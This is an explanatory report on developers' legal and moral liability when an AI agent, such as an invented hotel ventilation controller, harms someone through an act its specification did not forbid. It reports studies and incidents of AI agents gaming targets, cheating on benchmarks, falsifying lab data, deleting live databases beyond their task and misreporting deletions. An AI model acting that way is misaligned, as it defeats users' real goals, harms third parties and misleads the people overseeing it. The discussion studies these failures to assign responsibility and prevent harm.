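# Developer Liability When an AI System Causes Harm Its Specification Did Not Forbid

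## The question, the parties and a worked example

Developer liability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns when the person or firm that built an AI system must answer for harm the system causes. Businesses often have such systems built to order. The client is the person or firm that commissions the system and sets out requirements for the developer to meet. A feature requirement states what the system must do or achieve. A constraint states what it must not do, or a limit it must keep within. The specification consists of the feature requirements and constraints that the client and developer have agreed on. The hard cases arise when a system meets its specification but still harms someone through an act that the specification neither required nor forbade.

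AI agents make it more likely that a system will cause harm its specification did not forbid. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, so it can reach the goal in a way that neither the client nor the developer specified. In 2026, Solicitors Journal, an English legal magazine, could point to no judgment directly on who is liable when an agent causes loss. This report therefore uses an invented case to illustrate some points that decided cases would normally illustrate.

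### A hotel and its ventilation

Suppose a hotel chain commissions an AI agent to run the heating and ventilation in ten hotels. The specification has four lines:

- Feature requirement: control heating and ventilation.
- Feature requirement: cut energy use by 15%.
- Constraint: keep rooms between 19 and 23°C.
- Constraint: never override a fire alarm.

The agent shuts off the ventilation at night because the fans use energy and stopping them barely changes the room temperature. Energy use falls by 15%. Every room stays within its temperature range, the agent overrides no fire alarm, and no constraint sets a minimum for ventilation. But with the fans off, carbon monoxide from a boiler builds up and poisons a guest.

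The accident is realistic. *Carbon monoxide poisonings in hotels and motels* (Hampson, Hauschildt and colleagues, 2019) collected 115 incidents in American hotels, motels and resorts between 2005 and 2018, in which the gas poisoned 905 guests and killed 22 of them. A boiler was the source in 24 incidents. In all but one the gas came from outside the guest's room, sometimes from several floors away. The researchers worked from news reports and their own professional experience, so they probably missed cases. They also note that smoke alarms do not detect carbon monoxide, so the constraint about fire alarms does nothing for this guest, although it looks like a safety measure. A developer also could not have assumed that a carbon monoxide alarm would wake the guest, because as of March 2018 only 14 American states had statutes requiring them in hotels.

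Poor ventilation was the most common reason given for fatal accidental carbon monoxide poisonings in coroners' records from England and Wales. *Fatal Unintentional Non-Fire Related Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* reports that it accounted for 39% of the records that gave a reason. The paper's example is a vehicle engine running in an enclosed space, which is quite different from a hotel with its fans off.

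The technology in the example is slightly ahead of the published evidence. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of large language models (the text-producing models at the core of most current agents) in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four studies had reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation, though the reviewers acknowledge that journals lag behind engineering practice. One pilot took place in a working office. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that one such office trial cut energy use by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. A 15% target is modest by comparison. The hotel chain wrote the same two measures, energy and comfort, into its specification, and neither would reveal carbon monoxide in a bedroom.

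### The parties

Two firms could be called the developer. The model maker trained the underlying language model and sells access to it, and the application developer built the hotel agent on that model. The hotel chain is the client. The guest has a contract with the hotel for a room but no contract with anyone about the agent, and is in that sense a third party. The guest had no say in the specification and probably doesn't know the agent exists.

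Real supply chains are often longer. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, officials, academics and people from industry. Its list of actors also includes the firms that supply an agent's tools and the platforms on which developers build agents. One firm can fill several roles. For example, a model maker that sold its own hotel agent would also be the application developer.

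The roles matter because each party controls different things. In the working group's account, the model maker controls the training process, the choice of training data and the safety tests on the model. The application developer controls the agent's standing instructions, its tools, its access to other systems and the points at which a human must approve an action. The client in the hotel example controls the buildings and is the party most likely to know about an ageing boiler.

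English lawyers expect these differences to affect who pays. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the UKJT's view that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while makers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed when someone uses the model in a way the makers could not have foreseen. A hotel ventilation agent is a very narrow application, so its developer falls into the first group.

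### Where the agent's behaviour comes from

The four-line specification does not fully describe the agent, because an agent's behaviour also has several other sources.

Training comes first, before the model is put to work in any hotel. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a long document on the values and conduct it wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model working as an agent should fill in the details of an incomplete instruction itself while controlling side effects, such as by preferring reversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the objective. OpenAI adds that training can never cover every possible behaviour, and that a model may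 produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The hotel agent may therefore already have a trained tendency to avoid harming people, but the application developer would have to test whether that tendency extends to a fan at two in the morning.

The application developer then turns the specification into standing instructions in ordinary language, which would include the energy target and the temperature range. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that must follow a detailed procedure, and so has little to decide, from one told to use its own judgement. The hotel chain's specification names results but no procedure, so unless the developer adds one, the agent has wide freedom over how to meet the 15% target.

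Tools and permissions determine what the agent can do with that freedom. A tool might let it read a thermometer or turn a fan on or off, and a permission might let it read a setting without changing it. If the developer had given the agent only read access to the ventilation, the agent could have recommended the shut-off but not carried it out. The tools also determine what information reaches the agent. If the developer connected thermometers and electricity meters but no carbon monoxide sensor, the agent had no measurement of the danger.

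Last, a developer can put controls around the model, such as separate software that rejects any command to run the fans below a set speed. These controls work even when the model issues a bad command. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed prototypes that use language models to control heating and ventilation, and found no formal layer of this kind between the model and the equipment. They propose independent sensors, simple fallback controllers and software that enforces limits.

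The client's four lines therefore set a goal and a few limits. The model maker and the application developer decide much of the rest, if only because nobody can list in advance every act to avoid. Choices by all three firms contributed to the night-time shut-off, although none of them chose it.

IMDA's working group based its discussion on a different kind of failure. In its hypothetical case, a user, Alice, tells a personal assistant agent to ask her before any high-impact action, and then to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service holding her details is down and Alice is asleep, so the agent breaks into the cloud provider's servers and exposes other customers' documents in the process. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a similar real case. Alice's lawyers can point to the instruction her agent disobeyed, but the hotel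 agent didn't disobey any instruction. Its developer can argue that it delivered an obedient system, and the dispute is over whether obeying the specification was enough.

### Four questions in one

"Is the developer to blame?" sounds like a single question, but a person who asks it may want to know any of four things.

They may be asking about moral blame, meaning whether the developer acted wrongly and whether resentment from the guest or guilt on the developer's part would be fitting. Or they may be asking about compensation, which concerns whether the guest can recover money and from whom. The hotel chain is more likely to ask whether the developer delivered what it promised in their contract. A prosecutor would ask whether anyone committed a crime, which the state must prove to a higher standard than a private claimant has to meet.

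The answers can differ even for one company and one accident. In October 2006 carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler killed two British children, Christi and Bobby Shepherd, aged seven and six, in a hotel bungalow on Corfu. Their family had booked the holiday through the tour operator Thomas Cook.

The criminal case went to trial in Greece in 2010. The court sentenced the hotel's manager, a senior maintenance official and the electrician to seven years each for negligent manslaughter and cleared two Thomas Cook employees, according to Associated Press' *Greek court convicts 4 over carbon monoxide poisoning of 2 British children* (2014). The convicted men all appealed. The parents sued Thomas Cook and reportedly received about £350,000 each. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Children unlawfully killed in Corfu hotel* (2015), presumed that this was a settlement without any admission of liability.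 Thomas Cook then brought a contract claim against the hotel's owner for breaking a promise to provide safe accommodation. The company said it received £1.5 million, according to Travel Weekly's *Thomas Cook donates Corfu compensation to charity*, but Kingsley Napley put the figure at £3.5 million.

In 2015 an English inquest jury concluded that Thomas Cook had breached its duty of care, as Gander (2015) reported in *The Independent*. The company had failed to check the hotel's safety records. Its chief executive told the inquest that the company had no need to apologise because it had done nothing wrong. The company apologised only after the verdict, almost nine years after the deaths.

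The company's staff were not convicted in the criminal court, but the company paid the parents, collected a larger sum under its own contract, and eventually apologised. These outcomes are consistent because each concerned a different question. Similarly, the developer of the hotel agent might owe the guest money despite having fully complied with its contract, or it might have behaved badly without owing anything.

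### Contract, tort and strict liability

Private law, which deals with claims between people and firms, has two main routes to compensation, contract and tort. Contractual obligations come from an agreement, and ordinarily only the parties to it can enforce it or be bound by it, a rule called privity. The hotel chain can therefore sue the developer for failing to deliver what the contract required, but the guest cannot, and any cap on the developer's liability in that contract does not bind the guest. Tort covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Its duties apply whether or not anyone agreed to them, so it is the natural route for a guest suing the developer.

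The tort that matters most here is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A claimant has to establish four elements, which the law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI liability*, sets out in its summary of the UKJT's statement:

- Duty: the developer owed the guest a duty to take care.
- Breach: the developer fell below the standard of care the law required, perhaps by never testing what the agent did to air quality.
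- Causation: the breach caused the injury. The usual test asks whether the guest would have escaped harm but for the breach.
- Damage: the guest suffered a loss that the law compensates, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

A claim that fails on any one of these fails. The agent's perfect score against the specification is not on the list, but it can serve as evidence, most obviously on breach, where the developer will argue that it was reasonable to build what the client ordered.

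Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless, so a defendant who took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The claimant must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm and, for a product, that it was defective. Legislatures have applied strict liability mainly to defective products, and how far it covers software varies by jurisdiction. A new European Union directive covers software and AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The English statute generally applies only where the AI forms part of a physical product.

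### Why the agent itself cannot be liable

The agent shut off the fans, but AI systems lack legal personality, the status that allows human beings and companies to owe duties, own property and be sued. As Solicitors Journal explains, in most jurisdictions nobody can be liable without legal personality. The UKJT reached the same conclusion for English law. The agent also owns nothing from which it could pay the guest.

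Under vicarious liability, an employer is often liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, however careful the employer was. The UKJT rejected extending this rule to AI systems, because a system without legal personality cannot incur any liability for someone else to take on. On that view, neither the hotel nor the developer would be vicariously liable for the agent as its employer. The rule still applies when a human employee uses an AI system carelessly.

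Courts have tended to look to the people or companies behind an AI system. When an AI-run investment strategy led to litigation in London in *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), the claims were between the companies involved. The guest will likewise have to sue the model maker, the application developer, the hotel chain, or several of them at once. The UKJT, as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, thought it highly likely that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". For the hotel agent, a good deal then depends on how a court describes the kind of act. A developer might well say that it never expected the ventilation to go off all night, but it would find it harder to say that it never expected an agent with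 an energy target to turn things off.

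## What a specification's silence does and does not mean

None of the hotel chain's four lines told the agent to keep the fans running, and the developer will say so early in any dispute. How much this helps depends on how the specification relates to the harmful act. There are four possibilities:

- Required: the specification called for the act.
- Rewarded: the specification set a goal that the act helped to meet.
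- Silent: the specification neither called for the act nor ruled it out.
- Forbidden: a constraint ruled the act out, but the constraint failed.

A specification can reward an act without mentioning it. The hotel chain's specification had no line about fans, but stopping them brought the agent closer to its 15% energy target.

Changing one fact at a time produces the other cases. If the chain had added a line telling the agent to stop the fans from midnight to six, the specification would have required the shut-off. The chain would have chosen the dangerous act itself, and the complaint against the developer would be that it built what the chain asked for without objecting. If the line had instead set a minimum fan speed and the agent had stopped the fans anyway, the specification would have forbidden the act, and the chain could complain that it didn't get what it ordered. If the chain had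 never asked for energy savings, the specification would still have been silent about stopping the fans, but it would have given the agent no incentive to do so. The agent might still have stopped them, perhaps after misreading a maintenance calendar, but nobody reading the specification would have had reason to expect it.

An act is easier to predict when the goal rewards it than when the specification merely fails to mention it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose operator tells it to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Anyone who thought about the goal for a few minutes could have seen that pestering people might serve it, even though the operator didn't ask for harassment.

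This pressure remains when a target is presented as a wish instead of an order. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace scenarios, each with stated rules and a performance target. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to hit the target and one that only makes clear that hitting it would be good. In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs 50 eligible people a day. The files contain 30 eligible people and 25 more whose lab results fall just outside the limit. Under orders to reach 50, one model rewrote the 25 results and called this a data correction.

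Li and colleagues ran both versions on 12 models and obtained 473 complete pairs of runs. The models committed serious violations in 159 of the runs with an order and in 139 of the runs with only encouragement. Individual models' violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Other AI models scored the runs without human checks, and the scenarios are invented, so these rates don't predict how often real systems fail. The agents' instructions stated the rules, so the violations were forbidden acts. A line about fan speed would have made the hotel safer, but the developer would still have had to check that the agent obeyed it.

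### "Not forbidden, therefore permitted"

The developer's argument also assumes that the specification allowed whatever it did not forbid. Sometimes that is true. Suppose the chain also lets the agent control the lobby lights, and agrees in writing that the agent may choose any colour except red and that no other limits apply. If the lobby turns green, the chain has no grounds for complaint, because it agreed that the list of limits was complete and the colour of its own lobby was its to decide.

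The ventilation case meets none of these conditions. Nobody agreed that the four lines covered everything the agent must avoid. Even if the chain had signed a clause saying so, the clause would limit only the chain's own claims. The chain has no right to consent to carbon monoxide exposure on its guests' behalf, and the guest never agreed to the clause.

The general law and ordinary expectations about safety apply to a system whether or not the client writes them into the specification. A firm that orders a delivery robot doesn't have to write that the robot must not run people over. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about honesty. People judge fraud and plagiarism against expectations that usually go unstated, and an interviewer who wants to see a candidate's own work need not list every way to cheat. Whether an act the specification doesn't mention is acceptable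 can also depend on the purpose of the task. In the paper's example, looking up an existing proof is fine when someone simply wants a proof, but it is cheating when the task is to test whether the agent can find one.

Research on agent safety increasingly defines unsafe behaviour to include breaking unstated constraints. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts an agent's behaviour as unsafe if it breaks "either explicit or implicit constraints" of the task, and asks annotators to work out what a user could reasonably expect. Clients leave implicit constraints out because, as Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) observe in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, people take many of their needs and conditions for granted, often without noticing.

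A developer can object that implied constraints have no clear limit. If it must meet every expectation the client failed to write down, it cannot price the job or know when the work is finished. This objection is reasonable for matters of taste and convenience, such as how dim a corridor may get at night, but much weaker for physical injury, where hardly anyone disagrees about what the client would have wanted.

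The reason for the silence also matters. The chain may never have thought about ventilation, or may have assumed that any competent developer would protect it. Or the developer may have proposed a minimum airflow, only for the chain to delete the line to save energy. That deletion would help the developer defend against a claim by the chain, which made an informed choice, but would weaken its defense against a claim by the guest, because it would show that the developer knew about the danger and built the agent anyway.

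### Building agents to follow the law anyway

One response to a specification's silence is to give every agent limits that no client has to write. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their users or other principals. They mainly have in mind high-stakes settings such as government, and laws such as the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, a large change because AI systems currently lack legal personality. They offer this as an addition to the liability of developers and users.

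The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes a human agent keeps an independent obligation to obey the law. A caretaker told by an employer to "cut the energy bill" does not gain permission to bypass the electricity meter. O'Keefe and colleagues want the same to be true of AI agents, but warn that it may not be unless developers build it in.

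O'Keefe and colleagues argue that nobody needs to translate the law into code any more. Current models can already look up statutes and cases, and can read and reason about legal texts in ordinary language with some reliability. In future, they could also consult a lawyer about hard questions. This is a reply to an older objection that law is too open-textured to turn into code, since a programmer cannot write a rule that captures "reasonable care" in the way they can write one that keeps a room above 19°C.

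That answers the worry about understanding the law, but an agent also has to act on what it understands. Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own earlier runs. Of the 11 models that had committed violations, seven recognised at least 82% of their own violations as unethical, so being able to identify misconduct had not prevented it. There is also a problem with the law itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that some acts that are harmless when a person does them are damaging when an AI system does them at far greater speed or scale.

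In the hotel, following the law would have helped only a little. Switching off a fan is not normally a crime, but switching off this one was dangerous because of gas from a boiler, which the agent could not measure. An agent strongly disposed to obey the law would still have needed to know about the gas or about any ventilation rules for hotels. The developer could have supplied the rules through a search tool and the gas readings through a sensor, so even a law-abiding agent depends on what its developer connects to it.

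### Why specifications for agents are incomplete

A specification longer than four lines would have been better, but no length would have made it complete. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an agent's goals into transient goals, which it can set aside once reached, and invariant goals, which it must respect continuously. For a self-driving car, reaching a destination is a transient goal and avoiding collisions is an invariant one. Sifakis argues that neither kind can replace the other, because invariant goals only prevent bad outcomes and transient goals only get things done. The hotel chain wrote both kinds, but its limits covered only temperature and fire alarms, while the agent's target gave it a reason to interfere with anything that used power.

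Sileno and colleagues argue that the real world always contains more than a designer's model of it, so a design works only where conditions are stable enough to produce few exceptions. Ten hotels have different boilers, layouts and maintenance histories, so a specification that is safe for nine of them may not be safe for the tenth.

A specification can also be silent about side effects. In an example from Sileno and colleagues, someone asks planning software for the best way to catch fish, with a reward that rises with the catch and falls with the effort. The software recommends bombs. The user notices that bombs would destroy the ecosystem and adds a constraint. This works because a person with a wider view checks the plan before anyone carries it out. The hotel agent acted on its plan without such a check.

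Goals also tend to be proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the client wants. The chain wanted to run the same hotels with less waste, but the goal it wrote down was lower energy use. A proxy is "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can improve the proxy while making the real goal worse. The chain's proxy was hackable, because stopping the fans cut metered energy use while making the air dangerous. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of gaming in long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy is unhackable. Meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called specification gaming, and an agent can do it without ill will if it has a goal and enough freedom to find the gap between the proxy and the real goal.

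*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that badly misjudged a side effect. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and wide control over their own computers, with no restrictions on which tools they could use. One researcher, who was not the owner of an agent called Ash, asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after some pressing it offered to reset the whole email account. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email with the password was still in the online mailbox.

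Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research in which early systems needed countless explicit rules about what each action would change and leave alone. Ash did ask for confirmation, which many safety plans rely on, but it asked someone who had no right to give it. An approval step for the hotel's fans would similarly need to reach someone with authority over the building, preferably someone who knew about the boiler. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

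### Measured results

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. It covered 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, with 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. The correct action for each job was the same in every version. A fixed program checked whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than the job needed.

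Across five combinations of model and agent software, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets were the main problem. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe, compared with 8.6% when the target was at its vaguest. The agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They overstepped most often when working on shared infrastructure, where one command affects many things at once.

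These agents ran with human confirmation switched off, and newer models have replaced the ones Ji and colleagues tested, so the exact rates will have changed. Ji and colleagues also describe the pattern outside the laboratory, in a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working in a test environment, but nothing in its instructions confined it there, and it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

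CheatBench measures specification gaming more directly. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories, planted a clue to a shortcut in most of them, and used settings that made it clear that honest work was expected. In one task, the agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's data refers to a file containing the exact coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices it. Averaged over the ten categories, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9%. For one category, sycophancy, the score instead measured how far an agent's estimates moved towards the user's views.

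Three of their findings are relevant to the hotel. Adding a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating considerably but did not end it, and one model cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. Good conduct in one setting was also poor evidence of good conduct in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every run of the office-work task. Finally, the software around the model greatly affected how often it cheated. Excluding sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its maker's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. An application developer therefore cannot rely on a model maker's test results, because the developer's own software may change how the model behaves.

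CheatBench deliberately includes temptations, and a low score shows only that an agent didn't take those particular ones. Even so, by late 2026 a developer who gives an agent a target and broad control over equipment can consult published evidence that agents often pursue targets in ways their users would reject. How much this evidence counts in court depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have expected the kind of harm that occurred.

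### Errors in the code and errors in the requirements

Engineers distinguish between what Sileno and colleagues call implementation faults, which are mistakes in building the system, such as bugs, and design faults, which arise because the designer did not consider some situation. A wrong or missing requirement is a design fault, so the missing line about airflow in the hotel agent's specification is one. If the agent had misread a thermometer and let a room fall to 12°C, that would have been an implementation fault.

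The difference matters because ordinary testing is good at catching only implementation faults. Testers compare the system with its specification, and the hotel agent would pass every such test. Even formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its requirements, works only as far as those requirements are stated correctly. Ghanem (2026) concludes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that errors in a specification pass every check made against it, so the person who owns the underlying requirement has to review the specification itself.

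Ghanem also gives a formula that shows why adding more testers may not help. Let *b* be the chance that the builder makes a certain mistake in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the tester then misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a mistake escapes both is:

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance measures how far the two tend to go wrong in the same situations. Suppose each goes wrong in 10% of situations. If their errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and 1% of situations produce an undetected mistake. If they always go wrong in the same situations, the covariance is 9% and 10% of situations produce an undetected mistake, ten times as many. Ghanem applies the formula to AI models that write and check each other's code, but the arithmetic is the same for people who share a document. A builder and a tester working from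 the chain's four lines will both overlook ventilation.

Hazard analysis avoids this problem by starting from the harm. The analysts ask what could hurt someone, work back to the conditions that would cause it, and only then write requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where a drone might lose its signal and cannot use GPS. The engineers listed hazards such as hitting the mine's structure or, at worst, starting a fire or explosion, then analyzed those risks to derive safety requirements. Much of the work went into making sure that a drone in trouble could retrace its path and land safely. The hotel chain worked in the opposite order, beginning with what it wanted and then adding the limits that came to mind.

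The car industry has a standard for harm from systems that work as designed, ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022 to cover the "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. Under ISO 21448, a car's camera might work perfectly and still mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real one, so that the car brakes hard on a motorway. The standard counts an incomplete specification among the possible causes of such hazards.

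ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, the developer changes the design or restricts where the system may operate, then tests the result. For unknown hazards, the developer must search for them through varied simulations and road trials until the remaining risk is acceptably small. The standard covers only road vehicles, so the hotel developer has no duty to follow it but could still borrow its method. Whether a hazard counts as unknown also depends on how hard someone has looked. For example, a software team may not have known about a carbon monoxide hazard that a heating engineer would recognize.

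### What a hazard review of the hotel agent would have found

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits this kind of agent because it examines commands and does not assume that anything has broken. For each command, the analysts ask how it could cause harm if the system gave it in the wrong conditions, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong moment, or let it run for the wrong length of time. Applied to the fans, those questions might produce the following:

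| Problem | What could happen in the hotel | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Command in the wrong conditions | The agent stops the fans while guests sleep and a fuel-burning boiler is running | Keep a minimum airflow whenever a room may be occupied |
| Missing command | Gas builds up, but the agent has no reading that would make it restart the fans | Install carbon monoxide sensors and a separate controller that shuts down the boiler, restarts the fans and sounds an alarm |
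| Wrong moment | The agent stops the fans that bring air in before the fans that take it out, and the drop in pressure draws boiler fumes indoors | Stop and start the two sets of fans together |
| Wrong length of time | A short pause that would have been harmless lasts all night | Limit how long any pause can last |

The review would need people from both firms to fill in the table, because the chain knows which hotels have old boilers and the developer knows which equipment the agent can switch off. The four-line specification gave them no reason to do this together.

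The wording of the new constraints matters as well. If the developer only forbids the agent to stop the fans, the agent might save some of the same energy by closing the dampers, the flaps that let air through the ducts. Limits on measured airflow and gas levels cover both routes and others nobody has thought of. The developer would then have to test those limits in a real building. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on robots that grasp space debris, in which some requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but trials with physical hardware exposed problems.

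Reviewers can find only the hazards they think of, and Sileno and colleagues regard some design faults as inescapable, but this hazard was not hard to foresee. Boilers were already a documented source of hotel poisonings, and an agent with an energy target will look for equipment to turn off. Once the review had identified the danger, omitting the constraint would have been a choice, and a claimant might also argue that its absence made the agent a defective product.

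## Whether the developer is morally to blame

The hotel developer never carried out a hazard review, so it can honestly say it did not know that its agent might expose a guest to carbon monoxide. Its moral excuse runs like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and knew it might happen.
2. The developer did not choose to stop the fans and did not expect the agent to stop them.
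3. The hotel chain set the limits, and the developer met every one.
4. Therefore the developer is not to blame for the poisoning.

The premise about the chain's limits is meant to answer an obvious objection, that the developer should have expected trouble with the ventilation. The developer can reply that deciding what to guard against was the chain's job.

Nobody disputes that the developer helped to cause the poisoning. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), separates causing a harm from being morally responsible for it. In its example, a scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, which kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but condemning her would make no sense, whereas it would make sense if she had dropped the tube on purpose. The developer claims to be in the position of the scientist who stumbled.

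### Losing control after an earlier choice

The developer had no control over the agent at two in the morning. The chapter argues that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. It gives the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but is still responsible for the injury, because they knew the risk and chose to take it. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it traces blame back to an earlier moment when the person still had a choice.

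The hotel developer could have restricted the agent's control of the fans when it accepted an energy target, when it gave the agent the power to switch off fans, or when it released the agent into ten occupied buildings.

Tracing doesn't make people responsible for everything that follows from their choices. A driver whose first seizure comes without warning isn't to blame for choosing to drive, because they had no reason to think it dangerous. The earlier choice is blameworthy only if the person had reason at the time to expect harm of roughly this kind, even if they couldn't have known the details. The chapter makes this point about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, whose users can't know when or where an accident will happen, although the kinds of accident are limited and familiar. The hotel developer couldn't have known which guest would fall ill, but it could have known that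 an agent told to save energy would turn equipment off, and that people need ventilation for more than a comfortable temperature.

### Not knowing what one should have known

A developer that could have known of the danger but did not has a poor excuse if its ignorance is itself a fault. In the chapter's example, a driver who causes an accident by running a red light is responsible even though he didn't know the law forbids it, because anyone who drives has a duty to know the rule. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, honestly believing it is harmless, and the patient dies. The doctor had been sent literature warning about exactly this, but was too lazy to read it.

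Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish recklessness from negligence. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who has never bothered to have the brakes checked is negligent. They argue that because AI agents can be less predictable than other technologies, developers must test them extensively before release to avoid negligence.

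The developer's best answer is that the doctor and the driver ignored information that was in front of them. Nobody gave the developer information about ventilation, and people can't look up the answer to a question that has never occurred to them. If nobody thought of air quality, it is hard to say when the developer did something wrong.

That question can be hard for a private person, but it is easier for a firm that sells building controls, because somebody there decided how to test the agent. The team checked it only against the chain's four lines. Even without suspecting carbon monoxide, the team could have asked what might happen if each piece of equipment the agent controlled were off for a night. A firm that skips a hazard review is taking a risk, even if it can't identify that risk.

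Ignorance does excuse the developer for some harms. Suppose the fans had been suppressing a chemical reaction in a new kind of duct lining that no engineer knew about. A careful review would have missed the reaction, so skipping the review made no difference, and the developer's ignorance would be innocent. How much checking a developer owes depends on what could go wrong, and an agent that controls the air people breathe while asleep needs a lot of it. The law of negligence has its own test for what a developer should have known.

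### Duties to people who did not write the specification

The developer kept its promise to the chain by meeting the chain's limits, but it also owed the guests a duty not to endanger them, and the chain could not waive that duty.

An older rule about machines might support the developer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a manufacturer and an operator. An operator who runs a machine according to the manufacturer's manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not behave as the manual specifies. For example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is solely to blame, unless the candle exploded. The hotel agent did not depart from its specification, so the rule seems to put responsibility on the hotel chain.

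Matthias explains that a manual transfers responsibility because it lets the operator predict, and so control, what the machine will do. But the chain's specification isn't a manual. Its four lines described to the developer what the chain wanted. The chain's staff couldn't learn from them that the fans would stop at night, so they gained no control over that.

The developer also had duties that came with its expertise. The handbook chapter calls this "role responsibility," under which parents must keep their children safe and engineers must think in advance about the undesirable effects of what they make. It argues that AI developers must think even harder about these effects than other designers, because they often can't predict exactly what their systems will decide. Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that anyone who exposes others to significant losses by making risky decisions on their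 behalf owes them care. They discuss developers' duties to society as well as to users.

The guest's case shows why experts owe something to strangers. The developer knew what the agent could switch off and could have changed that, while the guest couldn't see the danger or do anything about it.

The developer was not an expert on everything, though. The chain knew more about its boilers, so the developer's main duty here may have been to ask. If it had asked whether any hotel burned fuel indoors, and the chain had wrongly said no, much of the blame would move to the chain. If the chain had said yes and refused to pay for a ventilation minimum, the developer would have had a strong moral reason to turn down the job. (Whether a client's instructions protect a developer in court is a separate matter.)

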